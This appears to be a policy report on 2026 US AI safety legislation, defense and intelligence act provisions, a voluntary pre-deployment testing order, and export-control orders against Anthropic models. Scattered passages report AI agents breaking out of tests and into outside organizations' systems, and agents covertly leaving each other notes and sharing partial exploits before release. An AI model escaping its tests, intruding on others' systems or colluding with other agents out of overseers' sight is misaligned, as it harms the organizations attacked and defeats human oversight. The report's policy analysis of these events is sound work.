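On September 16, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, sent Senate leaders their minimum terms. They wanted safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could add to. The letter mentions national security once and never mentions China. The signatories based their case on the summer's incidents and whistleblower reports. ARI had used the language of competitiveness for years, for example on synthesis screening, so the omission suggests it thought the incidents were now the better argument.

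None of this produced a vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and argued that a pause would make the country lose its edge over China. In the Senate, the Republican whip, John Barrasso, saw no solution close to a vote. Several Republican senators said they had hardly discussed AI rules at their policy lunch on September 15, the week after Coxon's warning. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, rejected President Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, but wanted the industry to write the first rules and Congress to put some of them into law.

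Some Democrats wanted more than the negotiators did. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks and opposed preemption by a weak federal standard. She has been considering her own plan since at least September, and Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes her framework for "catastrophic" AI risks. Bernie Sanders of Vermont was reportedly planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence.

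*Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by September 16 Congress had essentially run out of time to pass AI safety legislation before the elections. Nine days later, *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found little agreement among lawmakers. *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass in time was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs.

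Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed at the end of the month that their committee would not act before the elections. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the elections and the new Congress in January. The senators had still not released a bill.

### After the midterm elections

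Twenty-six House members announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19. Its chairs are Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, and Nathaniel Moran, the Republican sponsor of the shutdown bill. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) considers it notable that seven of the founders are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation.

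A caucus is a voluntary group of members and can't approve a bill. This one plans to promote bipartisan legislation and to have developers, officials and outside experts brief members after an AI incident. The briefings could help, because few members sit on the committees that handle AI. When the founders announced the caucus, they cited the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's later warning that its own models had also broken out of tests and entered other organizations' systems. They described misuse, loss of control and threats to national security together.

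Members of the incoming Congress want stricter rules than the current one has produced, but Trump can veto them. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees this as a chance for a light-touch law. The piece appeared on the blog of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group that generally opposes regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. That is seven more senators than it takes to end a filibuster.

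Sponsors can respond by weakening a bill until the president will sign it, or by attaching it to a bill he doesn't want to veto, such as a defense authorization act. Either way, they will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress.

### What moved members

The table ranks the proposals roughly by the strength of the duty they would place on developers.

| Proposal | Strongest duty on developers | Furthest stage on record |
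|---|---|---|
| Romney framework, April 2024 | Obtain a license before release | Outline only |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Pass a government review before release | Introduced; lapsed in January 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Follow a safety framework, accept outside checks, obey emergency orders | Referred to two House committees |
| Lieu–Moran bill, July 2026 | Keep a kill switch and obey shutdown orders | Introduced |
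| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft, September 2026 | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm | Talks stalled; no bill released |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Take part in government testing | Introduced; sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| CAISI bill, June 2026 | None | Unanimous approval by the House Science Committee |

The only proposal to win a committee vote is the one that imposes no obligations. This fits the theory that a security framing gets members to agree on information and institutions but not on obligations. But five introduced bills are too few to test the theory. If an ordinary bill has a 2% chance of becoming law, all five will fail about 90% of the time. If the framing raised each bill's chance fivefold, to 10%, all five would still fail 59% of the time. The framing could therefore help a great deal even though none of the bills has become law.

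The sponsors' own statements are better evidence of their motives, and sponsors talked about incidents more than about China. Houchin, Hawley, Blumenthal and the caucus founders all cited AI agents that had broken into outside systems. Opponents such as Johnson brought up China more than sponsors did. When sponsors mentioned leadership and adversaries, it was usually to reassure colleagues that a bill would not harm American companies, and seldom to explain why the bill was needed.

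Most of the proposals did not originate with the incidents. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill came about ten months before the Hugging Face attack, and the Great American AI Act came about six weeks before it. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill within days of learning about the attack, but they had probably been drafting it for longer. The attack seems to have made members more willing to speak up for existing bills.

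The attack Hugging Face disclosed may also have changed what members mean by a security threat. In the Romney framework, a foreign enemy or a terrorist used AI as a weapon. By the autumn of 2026, members of both parties were describing an American company's model as the intruder. That argument supports duties on American developers much more directly than rivalry with China does, but it had not yet won a committee vote either. The House Science Committee had approved the CAISI bill three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

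## The record in Congress: AI provisions in defense and intelligence acts

While the standalone bills waited in committee, Congress passed a number of AI provisions in the yearly authorization acts for defense and intelligence. Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through these acts. Trump signed the defense act for fiscal 2026 on December 18, 2025. Both chambers had passed it by wide margins, and it was the 65th consecutive annual defense act, according to Wilson (2025) in *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

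### Why a security argument opens this route

A bill's path through Congress depends partly on which agency would carry it out. If the Commerce Department would regulate AI developers, the bill usually goes to a commerce committee, where most such bills die. If the NSA would be responsible, the bill goes to the intelligence committees, which write a large bill of their own every year. Their members regularly hear about foreign spies, so advocates don't have to persuade them that the threat is real. If they like a proposal, they can add it to the annual bill, and it doesn't need a separate floor vote.

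Congress often passes the annual intelligence authorization bill as part of the defense act. In the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), for example, it is Division F.

Defense and intelligence bills are a limited route for AI safety rules. The armed services and intelligence committees oversee the military, the intelligence agencies and their contractors, so they mostly write instructions for agencies and terms for contractors. A duty on every AI developer would fall to other committees, whose leaders can object to its inclusion in a defense or intelligence bill.

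Negotiators also settle the final text largely in private. MeriTalk reported that the compromise version of the 2026 act, which the House Armed Services Committee released on a Sunday night, ran to more than 3,000 pages. A small provision can pass without a fight in a bill of that size, but negotiators can also weaken it without explaining why. The 2026 negotiators left out a proposal to preempt state AI laws, although Trump supported it.

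### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

| Provision | What it requires | Does it bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for AI contractors (section 1513) | The Pentagon must write security requirements and put them into its purchasing rules | Only if it works for the Pentagon, and only once the rules exist |
| AI security policy (section 1512) | The Pentagon must adopt a cybersecurity policy for its own AI | No |
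| Assessment of AI models | A Pentagon team must write standards for developing and buying models by June 2027 | No, though the standards could become terms of sale |
| Steering committee on advanced AI (section 1535) | Pentagon officials must plan for very capable AI | No |
| Ban on some Chinese AI (section 1532) | The Pentagon must keep DeepSeek's models and certain others off its systems | Only as a contractor, which may not use them in Pentagon work |
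| AI security guidance (section 6601) | The NSA must advise on protecting AI from theft | No |

Section 1513 comes closest to a binding rule. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the Pentagon must develop standards for physical security and cybersecurity, then require any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon to meet them, including cloud providers. The requirements will cover model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to build a model. At the strictest level, contractors must provide protection similar to that of the government's own national security systems, probably near the top of RAND's scale. Americans for Responsible Innovation counted the section among five policy wins in the act.

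Congress also wrote the race argument into section 1513. When the Pentagon sets the requirements, it must consider American "technological leadership" and weigh "the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI against the benefits of better security. A contractor can therefore cite the statute to argue for a weaker requirement.

Section 1513 sets no deadline for the requirements, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *CMMC for AI?* (2026). The Pentagon only had to send Congress a status update by June 16, 2026. The Pentagon is supposed to build the requirements on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), an existing program for certifying contractors' security that took years to set up. In July 2026 the Pentagon paused that program, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). The pause doesn't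 repeal section 1513, but for now the new requirements lack the certification program they were supposed to build on.

Section 1513 is some evidence against securitization theory, because Congress used its ordinary procedures to pass a lasting instruction to regulate AI companies. The evidence will remain weak until a contractor has to do something as a result.

The provisions on assessing models and planning for advanced AI are closer to the original safety agenda, but they apply to the Pentagon. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) says the assessment standards must cover performance, testing, security and ethical use. It adds that Congress did not ask for a list of prohibited and high-risk uses like the one in a Biden-era framework. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the steering committee must propose policies for reducing the risks of advanced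 AI, including systems approaching AGI. It must also assess adversaries' AI. Its duties end on December 31, 2027, which may be before systems approaching AGI arrive.

The ban on Chinese models removes a competitor for American developers and requires almost nothing of them. Yet even restrictions on Chinese companies can be loosened. In a July 2026 memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Department of Defense told its contracting officers to stop relying on the Pentagon's own list to treat Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, as a Chinese military company. It also told them to work on removing or revising cybersecurity certification (CMMC) requirements.

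### One provision from introduction to final text

The NSA guidance in section 6601 began as the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), which four House members introduced on June 11, 2025. The bill directed the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" for protecting advanced AI from theft. MeriTalk reported that one of the four, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on China, argued for the bill by saying that "the U.S. must win the AI race".

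The House Intelligence Committee copied the playbook provision into its yearly bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). In November, Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). In *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*, Kelly said of AI, "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable."

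Neither standalone bill became law, but Congress enacted a reduced version of their main idea. The final text appears in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025).

| | House bill, June 2025 | House intelligence bill, November 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Enacted, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | "AI Security Playbook" | Same | "Security guidance" | "Security guidance" |
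| Expected thieves | States and "other highly resourced actors" | Same | Same, with an emphasis on foreign ones | "Nation-state adversaries" |
| AI to protect | Systems whose theft would pose a grave threat, such as those expert in weapons, autonomy or self-improvement | Same | Same | "Advanced" AI, with no definition in the section |
| Government's role | Study which levels of security would need substantial government involvement | Same | No study | No study |
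| Contact with developers | NSA must engage with them | Same | Same | NSA "may collaborate", on a voluntary basis |
| Reports to Congress | After 90 and 270 days | After 180 days and one year | After 180 and 365 days | None |
| Public version of final report | Required | Required | Required | No report; NSA decides who sees the guidance |

The House committee mostly changed the details. It gave the NSA more time, told it to consult other agencies such as CAISI where appropriate, and dropped emergency plans from a list of security measures to study. Young and Kelly made a larger cut, removing the House text's entire study of the government's role, which included an NSA analysis of a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government facility. But they also made the practical advice more specific by asking for procedures to protect model weights and vet staff.

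The enacted version doesn't mention weights or vetting. It also leaves out criminal groups, which might steal a model without working for any state. Its one gain for safety is that it permits the NSA to work with companies and researchers on "model safety and security" and to lend them computing power.

None of the four texts placed a duty on developers, and the two House versions specified that the study of government involvement did not authorize any regulation. The negotiations removed the analysis that might have helped a later Congress write a binding rule, and the deadlines that would have shown whether the NSA was doing its job. Some instructions may survive in the committees' reports, since the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act* tells the executive branch to follow the directions in both.

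The China argument doesn't explain very well why the final law lost its wording on autonomous and self-improving systems. Moolenaar and his colleagues used that argument in June for a text that included the wording, which stayed in the next two versions. It was dropped in the final negotiations, and it isn't clear from the changes in wording why. The security framing does seem to have helped the idea pass quickly. The idea became law in about six months, while the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill was still waiting for a vote after a year.

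### The fiscal 2027 bills

The House passed its next defense bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a version that had only passed a Senate committee. *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) described a continuing fight in November over military technology cooperation with Israel. No final text was public by early December, so it was too soon to know which AI provisions negotiators would remove.

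Chip export controls were among the disputed additions. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026), a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in November that Congress should leave them out because they would harm the American AI chip industry.

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its own bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in May. Four of its provisions matter most for frontier developers:

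- The NSA would share intelligence about foreign threats with AI companies that serve the military or intelligence agencies. This three-year program could not set "standards, requirements, or best practices" for developing AI.
- The NSA would give outside researchers a secure place to test models before release, but only if the developer agreed. It would then offer guidance to inform "voluntary vendor actions".
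- The intelligence agencies would have to assess the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced chips or American model weights.
- Intelligence agencies could not use models that generate sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent, unless they added safeguards or granted a waiver.

The export provision would delay chip sales, but it would have less effect on exports of model weights, because the Commerce Department no longer requires a special license for them.

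The research provision could help address the complaint that security shuts out independent experts, because the NSA could restrict what researchers published only to protect classified or proprietary information. But the committee told the NSA to use computing resources created under Biden's now-revoked 2023 executive order, and developers could refuse to take part.

The ban on models that produce abusive images is the toughest of the four provisions, and it is unrelated to China. An agency would have to remove an offending model within 180 days, though it could give the developer a chance to fix the problem. One ground for removal is failure to meet the relevant part of an otherwise voluntary NIST framework. Congress could use the same method for safety by making dangerous results in CAISI tests a reason to stop buying a model.

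The Senate bill also deals with a form of loss of control over AI inside the government. Intelligence officials would have to consider rules for logging what AI agents do, detecting "unexpected behavior" and reversing unauthorized actions. Developers might have to build these features into agents they sell to the government, but the bill wouldn't require them for agents sold to anyone else.

### A condition of sale compared with a general duty

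| Question | Section 1513 (enacted) | Section 6601 (enacted) | Senate ban on abusive models (pending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Companies that build, run, store or host AI for the Pentagon | No developer | Intelligence agencies and their contractors |
| What must they do? | Meet security requirements once the Pentagon issues them | Nothing | Keep the models off national security systems |
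| Which dangers are covered? | Theft, tampering, insiders, weak supply chains | Theft and sabotage by hostile states | Sexual images of children and nonconsenting adults |
| Who checks? | The Pentagon | No one checks developers | Agency heads, or a federal court |
| What follows a breach? | Probably loss of contracts | Nothing | Removal of the model |
| How easily can it be withdrawn? | Repeal takes an act of Congress, but the Pentagon can delay | Repeal takes an act of Congress, but the NSA has no deadline | Repeal would take an act of Congress, but agency heads could grant waivers |

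A condition of sale could work almost like a general law if nearly every frontier developer wants government contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Losing a contract of that size would cost a developer about as much as some of the fines in pending bills. The FRONTIER Act's ordinary maximum fine, for example, is $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year.

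Security conditions on government contracts and a general legal duty have different effects when compliance is expensive. If strict security costs a developer $300 million a year and its government contracts bring in $200 million, it would do better to give up the contracts. A general duty with a fine of $365 million a year would make compliance the better choice. A real company might keep the contracts at a loss for the prestige or the access to classified problems. But a company that left could also develop models faster than competitors that stayed, a problem Aschenbrenner thought companies could not solve on their own.

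Security requirements imposed as a condition of sale can also miss the models that most need protection. Section 1513 covers AI that the Pentagon acquires. A developer's staff may use its newest model for months before anyone can buy it, and the section would not cover that model during this time unless it counted as part of an earlier system. The Pentagon must also tailor the requirements narrowly to the technology each contractor handles. If it applied them only to copies on government servers, a thief could take identical weights from the company's commercial servers.

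The government's interests as a customer can conflict with safety. The Lieu–Moran bill would require developers to be able to shut a model down, but Memorandum 11 forbids suppliers from keeping that kind of power.

Congress could close much of the gap by requiring any company that sells AI to the Pentagon to protect all its frontier models, including those it uses only internally. The requirement would not cover companies without federal contracts, and it would give contractors a stronger reason to stop selling to the Pentagon. But it would reach most of the leading American developers through a bill that Congress passes every year.

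## Case report: the 2026 executive order and its voluntary testing framework

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, covers models that companies plan to release to customers other than the government, whereas Congress's defense and intelligence acts mostly cover AI that the government buys. The order is the fullest test of the reframing so far, because an administration hostile to AI regulation adopted pre-deployment testing, a safety measure, in the name of cybersecurity and "global AI dominance". Trump also needed no votes in Congress, so legislators had no chance to weaken the order before he signed it.

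### What prompted the order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that seemed so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, such as big technology companies and banks. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and outgoing Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell soon called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, officials feared that attackers would use Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.5 against critical infrastructure.

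By early May some officials were considering compulsory tests. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a plan to require the Pentagon to test models that federal, state and local governments use. The draft order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 was milder. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the leaked text, under which developers could volunteer their most capable models for government review for up to 90 days.

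Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, spoke with Trump in the day before the planned signing. Sacks reportedly told him that companies were already cooperating, that any federal review could slow innovation and give China an edge, and that a voluntary process might one day become mandatory. Trump called off the signing, citing the US lead over China.

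The order faced other objections besides China. PPC Land (2026) mentions worries that a 90-day review would delay products or keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that run their own safety tests. Some reports blamed the absence of several chief executives who couldn't attend the ceremony. By contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign the order and wanted more oversight than it offered.

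White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within days. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling officials that the models were only getting more powerful, so the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Trump approved a 30-day version on June 1, once he felt enough of the industry accepted it.

The leaked draft and the signed order are nearly identical except for the length of the review window. The race argument therefore helped cut that window by two-thirds, along with the complaint that 90 days was too long for a fast-moving industry. It did not make the review voluntary, because the draft had already done that and ruled out licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with securing a voluntary framework while others pushed for a mandatory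 one, but he kept what was already in the draft.

The objection about China was stronger against the longer window. If the developer did nothing else in the meantime, a 90-day wait would use up between three-eighths and three-quarters of the American lead as CAISI estimated it, three times as much as a 30-day wait.

Signing the order may also have helped diplomacy. WIRED reports that Bessent could now explore a similar framework with China, after the administration put those talks on hold while it settled its own policy.

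### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order directs federal agencies to improve their cyber defenses and help hospitals, banks and utilities improve theirs. Section 3 deals with frontier developers. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) contains the full text.

Clause (a) gave Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to set up the classified tests and choose the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how close its model came to the threshold.

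Under clause (b)(i), a developer can ask the government to decide whether a model still under development is covered. The order gives officials no way to examine an unreleased model unless its developer volunteers it.

Under clause (b)(ii), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered five would still be taking part. The order counts back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe the window as the 30 days before public release. This could matter for a model like Mythos, which partners were using long before the public could, because the government would see it earlier than those reports suggest.

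Under clause (b)(iii), the developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get early access. Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Being chosen is also commercially valuable, and the order doesn't specify how partners qualify.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because the clause applies only to that section and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take two models offline. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company could not sue to enforce clause (c).

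No clause covers what happens when a model does badly, so the decision about releasing it stays with the company.

### Comparison with the 2023 order

| Question | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Developers of models above a training threshold, and owners of large computing clusters | No developer |
| What must they do? | Report on training, weight security and test results | Nothing; they may offer access for up to 30 days |
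| Which dangers are covered? | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Only cyber ability triggers coverage |
| Who checks? | Commerce, using companies' own reports | The NSA director decides which models are covered; several agencies take part in the review |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty in the section itself; any penalty would come from the Defense Production Act | Nothing |
| How easily can it be withdrawn? | By presidential order, as happened | By presidential order; a developer can also decline to take part |

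Trump's order improves on Biden's in one respect. Government experts would examine the model itself, while Biden's order mainly gave officials documents. A threshold based on ability can also cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which a threshold based on training computation would miss.

The 2026 order covers a much narrower range of dangers, however. It would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Nor would it cover a model that deceived its operators, unless that model also met the cyber threshold. This narrow scope is probably due more to Mythos than to the China argument, because the officials who wrote the order were responding to that model, which had alarmed them by finding software flaws.

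### The unpublished framework

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the framework and sent edits in late July. On August 3, two days after the deadline, an official said the framework had been finished on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) notes that the official gave no details of its contents. The next day the White House held staff-level meetings with the industry. An account on the AI Now Institute's website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

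It is unclear what the companies at the meeting agreed to. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that they accepted the proposed arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the White House announced no agreements. Even if the companies did accept the arrangement, it is voluntary and doesn't oblige them to submit any particular model.

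The public knows of the contents only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the meetings, who said that a covered model must be closed, have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks. They had seen no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". The second term could in principle include biological weapons, but the benchmarking process the order requires measures only cyber abilities.

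The framework reportedly excludes open-weight models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although Alibaba and DeepSeek were unlikely to volunteer for an NSA review. The exclusion matters more for American companies. Open-weight developers avoid a possible delay, which could help them catch up, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

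During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access by the company's employees. Nolan observes that this may restrict internal use of a new model, which earlier proposals often overlooked. But the restriction would come late, because officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. OpenAI's researchers traced the July attack on Hugging Face to early May, when agents working with an unreleased model began leaving each other notes and sharing partial exploits. A review in the last month before release could easily have missed this activity.

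The White House has resisted publishing the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News. By then, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports, the secrecy had united critics on the left and right.

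The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records. The government's first response ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration then declined to hand over key documents despite a September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

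### The senators' version of the China argument

On the day of the August meetings, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York and four other Democrats wrote to the administration to ask how officials judge whether a model is a national security risk, which agencies decide, what legal authority supports export-control orders, and what a company can do if it disagrees. They also asked how officials would avoid cutting off harmless users in the United States and allied countries (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

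The senators used competition with China to argue for clearer rules. If Washington can pull an American model without warning, they wrote, businesses will have a reason to switch to Chinese ones. This is the race argument used against informal control, and a developer could also use it to argue for a published statute.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the senators were missing the main point, that companies choose Chinese models mostly because they are cheap and easy to adapt. He agreed, though, that unpredictable policy makes things worse. DoorDash, for example, plans to keep sensitive work with an American provider and give routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models. If Bresnick is right, clear rules would remove one reason to switch to Chinese models but not the biggest one.

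### Gaps, a proposed repair and the defense

The Congressional Research Service noted in July that major developers might decline to take part, the government might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing money. Treasury, for instance, had not specifically asked for 2027 funding for the clearinghouse it must set up to coordinate fixes for software flaws. If the government collects sensitive details of many models, its systems also become an attractive target for spies.

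In October the Federation of American Scientists published Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which proposes a partial fix. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. She wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors, and NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

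These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. But they depend on federal sponsors, including the Pentagon, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Even with better assessors, developers would still have no duty to act on the findings.

Defenders of the order think a voluntary process is a sensible place to start. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it "a workable starting point". IAPP reports that White House spokeswoman Liz Huston told The New York Times that working with industry balances innovation and security. Speed also counts in the order's favor, since the administration went from order to framework in 60 days, while Congress had passed no binding rules for frontier developers.

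There is a good case for keeping the benchmarks secret, but it doesn't explain why the rest of the framework has to be. If the NSA published the hacking tasks used to decide whether a model is "covered", a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the government most. By contrast, publishing the criteria for trusted partners would not help anyone cheat on a test, and Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework itself is not classified.

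### Can a company refuse?

Some critics think developers have little real choice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has made much the same complaint. On this view, a company that declines a review risks losing government contracts or having officials halt its model under some other law.

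A hypothetical example suggests how likely a suspension would have to be for a company to accept review. Suppose a review delays a release by the full 30 days, and a company that refuses may later have its model taken offline for 18 days, as happened in June. Suppose also that a day offline costs three times as much as a day of delay, because customers leave. The suspension would then cost as much as 54 days of delay, so refusing makes sense only if the chance of suspension is below about 56%. If the company can prepare its launch during the review and loses only 10 days, the threshold falls to about 19%.

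The example assumes that cooperation prevents a suspension. Anthropic's experience counts against this, because CAISI seems to have tested one of the company's models only days before the government acted. If cooperating only halves the risk, a full 30-day wait is never worth it on these numbers, even if refusing makes suspension certain. The threat of suspension alone would therefore not make refusal impossible, and companies would need other reasons to cooperate, such as contracts, early warning of flaws or the goodwill of the White House.

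No company is publicly known to have refused. Developers may be afraid to decline, or they may find the review easy and useful. Smaller companies' interest in the framework suggests that some developers see participation as an advantage. The clearest evidence would come from a company openly declining and how officials responded.

Informal pressure of this kind is not a binding rule, even if it works. It can also vary with a company's standing at the White House. This is part of what Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel, means when she calls secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

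### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new body to coordinate federal AI policy. He had met the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as another head.

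Trump said the Force would serve the familiar aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI and would also protect American lives. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what powers it would have. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it was to consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. That would be a change from the framework, which the administration discussed mainly with a few large companies.

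The Force had formally adopted its charter by October 15, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It then told AI companies to report incidents, including cases of models going rogue, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It has a 120-day deadline, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the 120 days began the week of October 15, they will end in mid-February 2027.

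The call for reports covers models going rogue without an outside attacker, a danger that Order 14409 leaves out. But the Force, unlike California in SB 53, has announced no penalty for companies that withhold reports. Its strongest tools are probably its members' own powers. The FTC, for example, can sue a company for deceiving customers about safety, though not just for building a dangerous model.

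## Case report: orders to AI companies under national security powers

Developers can decline a review under Executive Order 14409, but the government can also compel them under older laws. The Commerce Department did so on June 12, 2026, when it applied export controls to two Anthropic models that customers were already using.

### The June directive

Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. According to the German broadcaster DW, anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organizations. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

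Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationalities that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick restored access in stages. On June 26, he wrote that "certain trusted partners", which were major American companies and government agencies, could use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On June 30, after Fable 5 had been offline for 18 days, he lifted the controls on both models. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had first reviewed the national security concerns.

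Some control over Mythos 5 remained after the directive ended. In a statement summarized by the news service MLex (2026), Anthropic said it could release the model to American organizations and would "coordinate with the government" before expanding access to other partners, including foreign ones.

### The legal power behind it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of export under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific Chinese customers, and that a public rule often follows. Lutnick's letter was new in covering every foreign national in the world, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims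 New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it an unprecedented use of export control laws.

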